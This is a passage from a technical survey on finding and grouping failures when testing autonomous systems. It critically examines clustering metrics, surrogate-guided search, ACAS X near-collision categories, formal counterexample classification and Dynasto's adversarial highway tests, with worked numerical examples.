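DreamTest predicts how a test will unfold as well as its outcome. It learns a world model from the step-by-step records in the log. Given new test settings, the model generates an imagined run, including the agent's actions. At each step it estimates the probability that the run ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. Suppose an imagined run ends after one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the failure estimates at those steps are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The run's score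 is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.50. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined runs.

Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with three kinds of search. Ranking draws 3,000 random candidates and picks those with the highest scores. The genetic algorithm and hill climbing both start from logged failures and change them to raise the score. They allowed each method 50 simulator tests and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of novel failures when ten copies of the model vote. The last column shows the best result for any other surrogate model, also with ten copies.

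| Agent | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates is statistically significant on parking and driving but not on the humanoid. Xu and colleagues could run INDAGO-Nexus only on parking, where it found 5.7 novel failures, compared with 0.5 for random testing.

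On the driving agent, replays greatly inflated the genetic algorithm's failure count. The algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run on average, but 33.0 of them were exact replays of failures in the log. The remaining 3.8 fell into 1.1 clusters, while the 12.2 failures from ranking fell into 4.8. Counting all failures would make the genetic algorithm look about three times as good as ranking.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search. It identifies the dense region of failures around a known bad road, so the genetic algorithm stays there and small changes reproduce the same crash. A less accurate model gives noisier scores, which can push the search elsewhere. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by adding noise to DreamTest's scores.

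Xu and colleagues also define novelty loosely. In the parking task, moving the agent's own car by a millimetre at the start is enough to make a failure novel if the setting is in metres. They acknowledge the problem and therefore also cluster the traces of the novel failures.

### Why one value of k can mislead

Suppose two tools find crashes that differ only in where they happen along a road. Tool P finds crashes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres, and tool Q finds them at 1 and 10 kilometres. K-means is applied to the combined set of six crashes, and the table gives the number of clusters that contain crashes from each tool.

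| | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool P | 1 | 4 |
| Tool Q | 2 | 2 |

With two clusters, the crashes from 1 to 4 kilometres fall in one and the crash at 10 kilometres in the other, so Q wins. With five clusters, each location has its own cluster and P wins. Neither answer is wrong, since a small number of clusters (k) favours failures that are far apart and a large k favours small differences between nearby ones. Reporting only one k, even one chosen by a neutral rule such as the silhouette score, hides that the winner depends on k.

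Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the count for every k from 2 to 40, with the same clusters for all tools. With ranking, DreamTest reached the most clusters at almost every k on parking and the humanoid. On driving, several other surrogates reached more clusters at small k, and DreamTest led only at larger k. The order changed as it did for P and Q, so the claim that DreamTest finds more varied driving failures holds only when the failures are divided into many clusters. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest led clearly on parking and the humanoid but did worse than other surrogates on driving.

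The sweep can't show which k matches the number of defects. The driving agent's trace contains only the car's distance from the middle of the road at each step. A car that misses a sharp left bend and a car that drifts off a gentle one could leave similar traces, and no value of k would reliably separate them. Xu and colleagues say that their clusters are only proxies for distinct faults. Neither they nor Bartlett's group described their clusters in terms of road or parking-lot conditions, or retrained an agent on the failures.

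### Coverage, entropy and sample size

Failure coverage, the share of clusters that a tool reaches, ignores how many failures each cluster holds. Entropy takes this into account. If p_i is the share of failures in cluster i and K is the number of clusters, then

normalised entropy = −(Σ p_i · ln p_i) / ln K, summed over i = 1 to K

Clusters without failures add nothing to the sum. Dividing by ln K, the largest value the sum can reach, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows three ways of spreading twenty failures over four clusters.

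| Failures per cluster | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

In the first row, one cluster has a share of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each. The large cluster contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.150, for a total of 0.588. Dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives 0.42. Coverage is the same in the first two rows, but an engineer who opens a random failure from the first set will see the large cluster 85% of the time. Each small cluster contains only one failure, so a repeat of the search could easily miss one of these clusters. If a cluster receives 5% of a tool's failures on average, a run with twenty failures misses it with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

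Coverage therefore grows with the number of failures, even if the mix of failures stays the same. Suppose a tool's failures fall into the four clusters with probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. On average, 5 failures cover 42% of the clusters, 20 failures cover 73%, and 100 failures cover nearly all of them. Two teams could run this tool for different lengths of time and report very different coverage.

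In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin's group corrected for differences in the number of failures each method found. For each experiment, they took the smallest number of failures found by any method, drew that many at random from every method's failures, and calculated coverage and entropy. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results.

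Equal samples limit every method to the number of failures the weakest one found. If that number is three and there are ten clusters, no method can score above 30%. Equal samples also ignore the advantage of a tool that finds more failures in the same time, which may reach rare clusters that a tester wants to know about. Xu and colleagues instead gave every tool the same 50 simulations and counted everything it found. Equal samples measure how varied a tool's failures are, while equal budgets measure how much variety a tester gets for the computing time, so a paper would ideally report both.

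### Reading SimFusion's two figures together

*SimFusion*, the driving-test method with 94% coverage and an entropy of 0.45, uses a classifier to choose between its simple and its detailed simulator. The classifier predicts from a scene's settings whether both simulators would produce the same test verdict. If it is confident that they would, *SimFusion* uses the simple one.

The team tested two driving systems in three scenes and compared the method with two searches, one using only the detailed simulator and the other using a surrogate model. They then grouped all the failures with HDBSCAN, which forms clusters wherever points lie close together and so does not need the number of clusters in advance. Each cell in the table below gives failures per run, coverage and entropy.

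| Scene | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 / 60% / 0.80 | 164 / 11% / 0.91 | 247 / 94% / 0.43 |
| Another car cuts in | 129 / 83% / 0.32 | 88 / 17% / 0.07 | 177 / 100% / 0.34 |
| Highway lane change | 16 / 77% / 0.48 | 37 / 55% / 0.54 | 44 / 88% / 0.58 |

SimFusion has the highest coverage in every scene, but its average entropy of 0.45 is lower than the 0.53 of the detailed simulator alone. In the braking scene, the surrogate has the highest entropy but the lowest coverage, because its failures are spread evenly over a small share of the clusters.

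The surrogate's 0.91 also shows that the entropy formula differs between papers. With 11% of the clusters reached, dividing by ln K, where K counts all clusters, could give 0.91 only if there were tens of billions of clusters. *SimFusion* must therefore have measured evenness over a smaller set, probably the clusters that each tool reached. By that formula, the split 10, 10, 0, 0 would score 1 instead of 0.50. Entropies from different papers are not comparable unless each paper gives its divisor.

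The method section of *SimFusion* doesn't mention sampling the sets of failures to equal size. SimFusion found more than three times as many braking failures as the detailed simulator alone, and some of its lead in coverage may come from this larger number. Pooling the failures before clustering can add to the effect, since a tool that contributes many failures also creates many of the clusters that count towards the total. But the number of failures can't fully explain the differences in coverage, because the surrogate found twice as many braking failures as the detailed simulator and reached less than a fifth of its coverage.

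### Fifty-two accidents and four scenarios

A stricter way to check clusters is to ask which differences between two failures affected the system at all. Li and colleagues report such an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool in which the autopilot under test drives every vehicle in the scene. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in an accident, but only 4 of those accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated one of the 4 and differed only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. These numbers come from the group's own earlier study and depend on its judgment of which objects were irrelevant.

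They cite a similar correction for AV-Fuzzer, the evolutionary tool that BehAVExplor was compared with. A manual analysis attributed 151 of its 192 accidents to the other vehicles. Removing accidents that the system did not cause can therefore shorten the list, and removing duplicates can shorten it further.

Software testers have faced the same problem for longer and can check their counts against repairs. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs to make it crash. Popular fuzzers count a crash as unique if the input made the program take a new path through its code. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, tested this rule on cxxfilt, a small program that decodes the names in compiled C++ code. They applied its developers' later repairs and grouped the crashes that each repair removed. Nine repairs accounted for about 57,000 "unique" crashes.

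A second common rule compares the functions that were active when the program crashed. It overcounted less, giving about 46 "distinct" crashes per defect in a run where the path rule gave about 500. But around 16% of its groups for one defect also contained crashes from another, so removing duplicates by this rule could hide a defect completely. The choice of rule also affected the comparison of tools, since one of the two fuzzers found many more "unique" crashes than the other but was only slightly more likely to find more defects.

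The check works because a software repair usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. If a crash disappears after the repair, the repaired defect probably caused it, although one repair can fix two defects. Retraining an agent on all its failures at once, as with the controller retrained on AutoFuzz's violations, would be weaker evidence of a shared cause. A closer equivalent would be to retrain separate copies of the agent, each on the failures from one cluster, and see whether the failures in the other clusters remain.

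## Sorting near mid-air collisions into categories with logical descriptions

K-means can sort failures into clusters, but an engineer still has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common. A grammar-based decision tree sorts failures by yes-or-no questions, and the answers describe each group. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* to find out why some simulated aircraft still came dangerously close to each other despite ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision.

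### Questions about a whole recording

An ordinary decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, but a flight recording has a new value for every quantity each second. The tree treats the vertical speeds at second 20 and second 30 as unrelated quantities, so it needs a separate comparison for each second at which a sudden climb might occur.

Lee's group replaced the thresholds with logical expressions about the whole recording. An expression with the operator F ("eventually") is true if its condition holds at some point in the recording, and one with G ("globally") is true if its condition holds throughout.

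A context-free grammar, which is a set of substitution rules, determines which expressions the tree may use. A slightly simplified version of the paper's example has four rules:

- *question* becomes F(*condition*) or G(*condition*)
- *condition* becomes "advisory active", "pilot responding", "*condition* and *condition*" or "*quantity* < *number*"
- *quantity* becomes "vertical rate" or "airspeed"
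- *number* becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

A program starts with the symbol *question* and keeps replacing symbols until none are left to replace. For example, it can produce F(advisory active and vertical rate < 2). A list of stock phrases is then used to translate this into English as "at some point, the advisory is active and the vertical rate is less than 2."

To build the tree, the program searches the grammar for the expression that best separates failures from safe runs. It divides the recordings by whether the expression is true and repeats the search on each part. It stops when a part contains only one outcome or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Each end point, or leaf, is a category, and its description lists which expressions on the path to it are true and which are false. Every recording falls into exactly one leaf.

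### One split worked by hand

The program gives each expression a score, f = w1·I + w2·N, and looks for the one with the lowest score. N is the length of the expression, counted as the number of steps in its derivation. I measures how mixed the outcomes are in the two resulting groups. A group in which a share p of the recordings are failures contributes 2p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the recordings have the same outcome and 0.5 if they are evenly split.

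The six encounters below are invented. The rate difference is the gap between the two pilots' target vertical speeds, listed at three moments.

| Encounter | Rate difference (ft/s) | Smallest altitude gap (ft) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 60, 20 | 300 | near collision |
| Q | 70, 15, 10 | 250 | near collision |
| R | 10, 10, 20 | 80 | near collision |
| S | 10, 20, 15 | 400 | safe |
| T | 30, 25, 20 | 500 | safe |
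| U | 20, 10, 40 | 350 | safe |

The expression G(rate difference < 50) is false for P and Q, which both fail and contribute 0. It is true for R, S, T and U, one of which fails, so this group contributes 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The threshold "rate difference at the second moment < 50" separates only P from the rest, leaving a group of five with two failures, for which I is 0.48. The expression with G is better because it detects the spike whenever it occurs.

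A longer expression might isolate P, Q and R and bring I down to 0. If it has 14 steps and the short one has 6, then with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.05 the long one scores 0.70 and the short one 0.675, so the program keeps the short one. It can then divide R, S, T and U with F(altitude gap ≤ 100), which isolates R. In R's category, the rate difference always stays below 50 and the altitude gap falls to 100 feet or less at some point.

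The formula gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size, so the tree can produce very small categories.

### Near mid-air collisions in simulation

ACAS X advises pilots during roughly the last minute before a possible collision, for example by telling them to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of ACAS X, TCAS, follows many if-then rules that are hard to change without side effects. ACAS X instead looks up the current situation in a table of numbers, which a program has optimised by assigning a large penalty to collisions and smaller penalties to advisories. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision at below 10%.

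Lee's group used 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, produced while stress-testing a prototype of ACAS X. Of these, 863 were near mid-air collisions. Each recording contained 77 quantities, such as altitudes, pilot commands and advisories, measured every second for 50 seconds. In the first version of the paper, which used 38 quantities, Lee and colleagues explain that they cut each recording off five seconds before the closest approach because the tree would otherwise have split on the 500-foot and 100-foot limits that define a near mid-air collision.

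They searched the grammar in three ways. Random search makes substitutions at random, grammatical evolution evolves lists of numbers that encode the substitutions, and genetic programming evolves the expressions themselves by swapping parts between them. The table shows averages over 20 trials, each tested on the 30% of encounters held out from training. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and is averaged here over the two outcomes.

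| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, genetic programming | 95.9% | 0.878 |
| Grammar, grammatical evolution | 95.8% | 0.877 |
| Grammar, random search | 95.8% | 0.877 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.8% | 0.804 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 87.1% | 0.713 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 92.5% | 0.613 |

Accuracy is a weak measure here, since a program that labeled every encounter safe would score 91.4%. The F1 scores are clearly higher than the ordinary tree's. Random search did almost as well as the two evolutionary methods, so the gain comes almost entirely from the expressions rather than the search method.

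The published averages also imply that the tree caught about 84% of near collisions, and that about 72% of the encounters it classified as near collisions really were. Only 8.6% of all encounters were near collisions, so the descriptions as a whole pass the test of picking out encounters with a much higher failure rate, including on new encounters. Lee and colleagues don't give the failure rate for each category.

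### Six categories

The tree had four levels of questions and 16 leaves, six of which were categories of near collisions. For each category, the table gives the most informative answers, followed by the researchers' interpretation of the encounters. In the first four categories, the pilots' intended vertical speeds differ by at least 50 feet per second at some point.

| | Other answers from the tree | What happens |
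|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altitude gap stays above 100 ft, and pilot 2 always aims to climb | Both aircraft climb, then the lower one suddenly climbs much faster |
| 2 | Altitude gap stays above 100 ft, and pilot 2's intended speed is at some point 30 ft/s or more from the advised one | Both aircraft manoeuvre towards each other at the last moment |
| 3 | Altitude gap falls to 100 ft or less, and the two advisories have the same sign for at most 23 seconds | A sharp early manoeuvre brings both aircraft to the same altitude |
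| 4 | Altitude gap falls to 100 ft or less, and the two advisories have the same sign for more than 23 seconds | Advisories come late, and pilot 2 manoeuvres hard against the advice |
| 5 | Speeds always differ by less than 50 ft/s, and pilot 2 never responds to a current advisory | The aircraft cross in altitude without an advisory, then turn back towards each other |
| 6 | Speeds always differ by less than 50 ft/s, pilot 2 responds, and aircraft 1 is told to cross the other's altitude | The aircraft cross before a pilot has reacted, and following the advice brings them closer |

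Category 1 contains only two encounters, and Lee's group doubts that any reasonable system could have prevented them. The simulated pilots take five seconds to react to a first advisory, and the sudden climb leaves them at most five seconds. Real pilots rarely manoeuvre so violently. The developers could therefore set this category aside, as the crosswalk researchers did with pedestrians who walked into stopped cars.

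Categories 5 and 6 are more useful because they involve the system's own decisions. In category 5, ACAS X withholds an advisory because the aircraft seem to be moving apart safely and it is designed to avoid needless alerts. The developers could lower the penalty for an alert and optimise the table again, but pilots would then get more false alarms in other encounters. They could also use the description of category 5 to check whether the next prototype has fewer such encounters, but the paper reports no such comparison.

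No documented change to ACAS X is attributed to the categories. Lee and colleagues write that their results "were used to inform the development of ACAS X" but name no change. In their longer paper on adaptive stress testing, they write that they reported their findings to the developers. Katz and colleagues describe specific changes, but these had other origins. For example, nine months of trial flights across the United States led to updates of the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

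### What the grammar leaves out

Anyone can check a description from the grammar against new recordings, and a program can count how often it applies. The tree learns from both failures and safe encounters, so it searches for features that distinguish the two. K-means uses only the failures and may group them by features that safe encounters share.

Some of the descriptions would also let researchers estimate how often the conditions they describe occur in real traffic. Katz and colleagues describe models of aircraft encounters based on nine months of American radar data, which include vertical speeds and altitudes. However, radar can't measure another quantity in category 5, the number of seconds left in a simulated pilot's reaction time.

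The main weakness is that F and G apply to a whole recording and can't express that one event follows another. The researchers describe category 5 as aircraft crossing and then turning back, but none of its four answers mentions a crossing, so they must have got that from the recordings themselves. They point out that a richer temporal logic could find more intricate patterns.

Other answers are easy to misread. In category 4, "the two advisories have the same sign for more than 23 seconds" usually means that neither aircraft had an advisory, because the program records a missing advisory as zero. The difference of 50 feet per second, which Lee's group interprets as aggressive manoeuvring, also arises when one pilot obeys an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the other obeys one to descend at that rate.

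The tree also can't identify causes outside the recorded data. For example, if the grid of situations in the ACAS X table were too coarse at some point, no expression in the grammar could show it. The six categories come from a single tree, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether the trees from other trials produced similar categories.

### Descriptions that guarantee a failure

A category from the tree can include safe encounters. *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) instead requires every run that fits a description to fail. Checking this requires a formal model in place of a simulator. A formal model is a mathematical description of a system that a program can search exhaustively.

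In the introductory example, Alice and Bob exchange messages that Eve intercepts. Eve can read plain text, and she learns the key once she has seen an encrypted message. The requirement is that she never reads a secret. Infinitely many runs violate it, since Alice and Bob can send any number of harmless messages first, but two descriptions cover them all. Either someone sends a secret in plain text, or someone sends an encrypted secret after Eve has learned the key.

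The user supplies a vocabulary of predicates, such as "equals" and "comes before", and the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a run that violates the requirement.
2. It lists every fact about the run that the vocabulary can express and joins them with "and".
3. It checks whether every run that fits this description violates the requirement. If not, the vocabulary is too poor and the program stops without a result.
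4. It removes facts that the guarantee doesn't need, so that the description covers more runs.
5. It excludes all runs that fit the description and returns to step 1, until no violations remain. It then drops any description that the others make redundant.

The vocabulary affects the number of classes, much as k does in k-means. Suppose a number starts at 1, can rise or fall by one at each step, and must stay at 1. If the vocabulary has only "less than 1", the program can't describe a run that reaches 2, so it finds no classification. Adding "greater than 1" gives two classes. With "not equal to 1", one class is enough.

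Vick and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which sets up a secret key between two parties and has known weaknesses. They counted 270,000 violations before the computer ran out of memory, and the program reduced them to two classes. In one class, Alice sends a message and Eve later has the key. This description nearly restates the failure, because the requirement is that Eve never gets the key. Lee's group had cut off the last seconds of each encounter to avoid this problem.

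The researchers then added a predicate for replay attacks, in which Eve resends an earlier message unchanged. For the version of the protocol with this weakness, the program produced a third class that describes the attack. This class is more informative than the first two and overlaps with them, which the method allows. But the program produced it only after someone who knew about such attacks had supplied the predicate.

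The guarantee also applies only to runs up to a fixed length, at most 100 steps in these tests. A search at that length took 33 minutes with the replay predicate and 11 minutes without it. Exhaustive methods are harder to apply to a system like ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues note that users often have to simplify the model or check only parts of it. In a noisy simulation, a single safe run rules out a description, even if every other run that fits it fails.

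### Grouping a ferry's collisions by their shape

Failures can be clustered without a grammar or a formal model. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied adaptive stress testing to a small autonomous passenger ferry, using a learning agent to steer another vessel into the ferry's path. The ferry was not responsible for most of the first collisions, so the researchers changed the search problem, ending up with four versions, and then clustered the collisions they found.

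They measured similarity with a form of dynamic time warping, which compares two recordings after stretching or compressing them in time. It matches each value in one recording with one or more values in the other, in order, and the distance is the total difference for the best matching. In the earlier example, padding with zeros made the car that crashed early (10, 11, 12) look further from the car on the same route (10, 11, 12, 13) than the car that drove differently (10, 12, 14, 15) did.

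Time warping reverses this order. It matches the second car's final 12 with both 12 and 13, for a total difference of 1. For the third car, the best alignment matches 10 with 10, both 11 and 12 with 12, and 13 with both 14 and 15, for a total difference of 4. The two cars on the same route are now the closest pair.

K-means also has to calculate an average for each cluster, which is awkward when the recordings are stretched differently in time. The ferry researchers used soft dynamic time warping, which replaces the single best matching with a smooth blend of all matchings. The distances then change smoothly as a cluster's centre changes, so a program can improve the centre step by step.

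However, time warping can hide differences that matter. A ferry that starts to turn five seconds late can look almost the same as one that turns promptly, although the delay may have caused the collision. The method returns groups of similar paths, with a typical path for each, and a person must then decide what the paths in each group have in common. The decision tree would also need human judgment for a complete explanation, but it provides a rule to start from.

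### Learning rules from incident reports

More recently, *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) used records of real traffic to look for the conditions that make traffic on airport runways dangerous. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules that cover all the dangerous examples and none of the harmless ones. One of the rules flags a possible collision when one aircraft is landing on a runway and another is crossing it.

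The dangerous examples came from official incident reports. A language model converted each report into facts from a fixed vocabulary, such as "landing on runway" or "holding on runway". A second model that can interpret images did the same for maps of normal traffic. Both models make mistakes, so the program paired each report with a normal scene and discarded the pair if no rule could separate them. It then added the remaining pairs one at a time, keeping only data that some set of rules could still classify perfectly. Finally, it deleted every rule that covered less than a fifth as many incidents as the rule that covered the most.

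This last step removes rules that result from mistakes in the data, but it can also remove correct rules for rare accidents. A tester looking for distinct failures would want to keep the correct rules, or at least inspect them before deleting them.

The program learned 15 rules from 300 reports. On 38 test scenarios, 28 of them real, the rules caught 39 of 44 dangerous examples and raised no false alarms on 44 harmless ones, for an F1 of 94.0%. A language model that wrote rules directly from the reports reached 70.4%, and logic programming without the step-by-step filtering reached 50.8%. With only 44 harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would be too high at an airport where almost all traffic is harmless.

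The researchers wrote the facts for the test scenarios by hand, so the result doesn't show how the rules perform when a model extracts the facts. To confirm that the vocabulary could describe the scenarios, they also used it to write rules that classified every test example correctly. This shows that the learned rules missed some dangers that the vocabulary could have expressed.

In *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior*, Lindahl (2026) reports that the team wants to combine the rules with software that predicts aircraft movements, so that air traffic controllers know which rule an aircraft is about to break. The rules describe dangerous traffic, and no system is under test, so they could become triggering conditions only if a tester showed that such traffic makes a particular system fail.

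The rules also cannot represent time, and they can describe only what aircraft are doing and how runways relate to each other. Lindahl describes a near miss in New York in which a crew acknowledged an instruction to wait but kept moving towards a runway where another jet was landing. A rule about crossing during a landing could flag the danger, but the vocabulary has no terms for the instruction the crew failed to follow.

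## Grouping highway collisions by their sequence of events

The order of events matters on a highway, but neither the decision tree for ACAS X nor the rules learned from runway reports can express it. A vehicle that cuts in and then brakes endangers the car behind it, while one that brakes and then leaves the lane may be harmless. *Dynasto* presents a tool that groups simulated collisions by the order of such events. A learned adversary first causes the collisions, and a second search replays its actions from new starting positions. Rules then discard collisions the car could not have avoided. The tool's "failure modes" group collisions by pattern of behaviour, not by cause.

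### An adversary and its replays

The tests run in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator that researchers use to train driving agents. A car drives on a two-lane highway with one other vehicle, the adversary, which tries to make the car crash. Each chooses from five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Both receive the exact positions and speeds of the two vehicles, so no collision can result from a sensor error.

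In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella trained controllers for this car by trial and error, rewarding them for driving fast, keeping to the right lane and avoiding collisions. Dynasto tested two of these controllers. One had trained with a single vehicle controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the crosswalk study, and the other with four such vehicles that drove more cautiously.

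In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains the adversary. Every run starts with both vehicles at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. The adversary earns up to 1 point per time step for being closer than a safe distance, and 30 points for a collision that satisfies the rules. For any other collision, it loses one point for every five metres by which it was too close when it began its manoeuvre. For example, if the safe distance is 10 metres and the adversary brakes 4 metres ahead of the car, it loses 1.2 points. Because this penalty is so small, the adversary avoids such collisions mainly because they don't earn the 30 points.

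The second stage varies the starting conditions, which the adversary can't control. A genetic algorithm picks one of the recorded failures and sets the position, speed, heading, lane and target lane of both vehicles. The program then replays the adversary's recorded actions, while the car chooses its own actions in response. Suppose the adversary carried on for three steps, changed lane and slowed down. If it starts closer to the car, it cuts in at a shorter distance. If the car starts in the other lane, the same lane change may take the adversary out of its way. The adversary can't adapt, but the tester gets many variations of a successful attack without retraining the adversary.

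### Which collisions count

The rules discard a collision if, at any moment before it, the adversary did one of the following:

- It cut in at less than the safe distance.
- It braked in front of the car, in the same lane, at less than the safe distance.
- It accelerated behind the car in the same lane.

At the crosswalk, Corso and Du's group used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to judge how the car responded. Dynasto's rules judge how the adversary behaved. When both vehicles are in the same lane, the safe distance is

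d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f·τ + d_min

Here v_f is the speed of the following vehicle, v_l the speed of the leading one, a the braking both can achieve (5 m/s²), τ the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and d_min a margin of 5 metres. The safe distance is 10 metres if both drive at 25 metres per second, and 55 metres if the car drives at 29 behind an adversary driving at 20.

Ten metres is very short at 90 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) defines danger using the RSS distance, with settings chosen to roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Those settings give 42 metres for the same two speeds. If the adversary brakes 15 metres ahead of the car, Dynasto attributes the collision to the car, although the gap was already far below 42 metres.

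The formula's reaction time is also optimistic. The controllers from Doreste's group make one decision per second, which is the simulator's default according to the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide. The Dynasto paper doesn't mention changing this setting. With a reaction time of one second, the formula gives 30 metres, so some collisions may be due to the interval between decisions. The effect is probably smaller than the formula suggests, because the normal speed range in this simulator is 20 to 30 metres per second and the adversary can't brake to a stop.

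The rules can also discard collisions that should count, because they apply to the whole run. If the adversary brakes too close to the car once, a collision several seconds later is treated as invalid, even if the car caused it by changing lanes carelessly. The developers calibrated the rules on 50 hand-labelled runs but don't report how often the rules and the labels agreed.

### From a run to a string of events

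Before grouping the valid collisions, the program removes near-duplicates. It describes each collision with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight steps. If two descriptions are closer than a threshold, it keeps only one of the collisions. The developers set the threshold using about 100 runs they had sorted by hand, but they don't give its value.

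The 24 numbers are too sensitive to small differences in the paths to be used for grouping. Reimann and colleagues conclude that the scenario descriptions in ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving, are not adequate for classification either. The standard lists 24 highway scenarios, such as a cut-in while the car keeps its lane. The researchers translated them into temporal logic and applied seven of them to 32,398 encounters, recorded on German highways, in which two cars came dangerously close after a safe start. Their most complete version recognised 96% of these encounters, but each recognised encounter matched 2.2 scenarios on average. For example, a slower vehicle that cuts in can match both the cut-in and the deceleration scenario.

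Dynasto instead gives every time step a code:

| Code | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the events below |
| 1 | The car changes lane beside the adversary and hits it |
| 2 | The car cuts in ahead of the adversary |
| 3 | The car moves out of the lane ahead of the adversary |
| 4 | The adversary changes lane beside the car and hits it |
| 5 | The adversary moves out of the lane ahead of the car |
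| 6 | The adversary cuts in ahead of the car |
| 7 | The adversary slows down ahead of the car in the same lane |
| 8 | The adversary slows down ahead of the car in the other lane |
| 999 | Collision |

The string [0,0,0,6,0,0,7,7,999] represents a run in which nothing happens for three steps. The adversary then cuts in, drives on for two steps and slows down for two more, and the car hits it.

The program compares strings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The size of a code doesn't matter, so replacing 6 with 7 counts the same as replacing 6 with 0. If the same run starts one step later, its string has one fewer leading 0, so the distance is 1. The string [0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0,999], in which the car moves out of the adversary's lane before the collision, has a distance of 3 because the 6 and both 7s must change.

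Edit distance gives steps without events the same weight as events. If the adversary cuts in and brakes the same way but five steps later, the string has five more zeros at the start and the distance is 5. The program would treat this run as less similar to the original than the run with a different manoeuvre. Dropping the zeros and merging repeated codes would avoid this. The two runs with the cut-in would both become [6,7,999], at distance 0, and the other would become [3,999], at distance 2. But this would also remove the timing, and it matters whether the adversary brakes immediately after cutting in or ten seconds later.

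The codes also leave out the car's own braking, although the developers define a test for it. A car that brakes too late and one that never brakes can therefore produce the same string. When two events coincide, the program adds their codes, and the sum can be ambiguous. If the car changes lane into the adversary (1) while the adversary, slightly ahead, is braking in that lane (7), the sum is 8, which is also the code for braking in the other lane. The developers argue that adding codes causes no ambiguity because codes 0 to 6 exclude each other, but that does not rule out adding 1 to 7.

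### Linking similar strings

The program links each run to its most similar neighbours and gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the edit distance. A link to an identical string has weight 1, a link at distance 1 has weight 1/2, and a link at distance 3 has weight 1/4. The Leiden algorithm then searches for the division into groups with the highest modularity. This measure compares the weight of the links inside each group with the weight expected if the links were placed at random:

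Q = Σ [ W/m − (S/2m)² ], summed over all groups

Here m is the total weight of all links, and W is the total weight of the links inside a group. S is the sum of the total link weights of the runs in the group, including their links to runs outside it.

Suppose six runs form two trios. Every pair within a trio is at distance 1, and a single link at distance 3 joins the trios. The total weight m is 6 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.25. For each trio, W is 1.5 and S is 3.25, so the division into two trios has a modularity of 2 × (0.462 − 0.25) = 0.42. Putting all six runs in one group gives 0, and leaving each on its own gives −0.17. The algorithm would therefore choose the two trios. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the tester to specify the number of groups.

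The Leiden algorithm improves on the older Louvain algorithm, which moves one item at a time to a neighbouring group whenever this raises modularity. An item that held its old group together can move away and leave the rest in unconnected pieces. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Leiden guarantees connected groups, so a chain of links joins any two collisions in a group, but the collisions at the ends of a long chain can still be very different.

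Dynasto puts every collision in a group. Its developers count this as an advantage because methods such as HDBSCAN often leave many outliers for people to inspect, but it's a drawback for a tester who wants rare failures. Dynasto links even a collision unlike any other to its nearest neighbours, however distant. If these all belong to one group, joining that group changes the modularity by (w/m) × (1 − S/2m), where w is the total weight of the new member's links, m is the total weight of all links, and S is the sum of the existing members' total link weights. This change is always positive, no matter how small w is, so the unusual collision ends up in a group of ordinary ones. Listing the collisions with the weakest links would be an easy way to find such cases.

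### More failures and more groups

In the Dynasto experiments, each method had a budget of 4,000 units, and every experiment was repeated at least ten times. Training the adversary used 3,000 units and searching over starting conditions used 1,000. The paper calls the units "steps" in one place and "test executions" in another, which would be very different budgets, since one run can last 40 steps.

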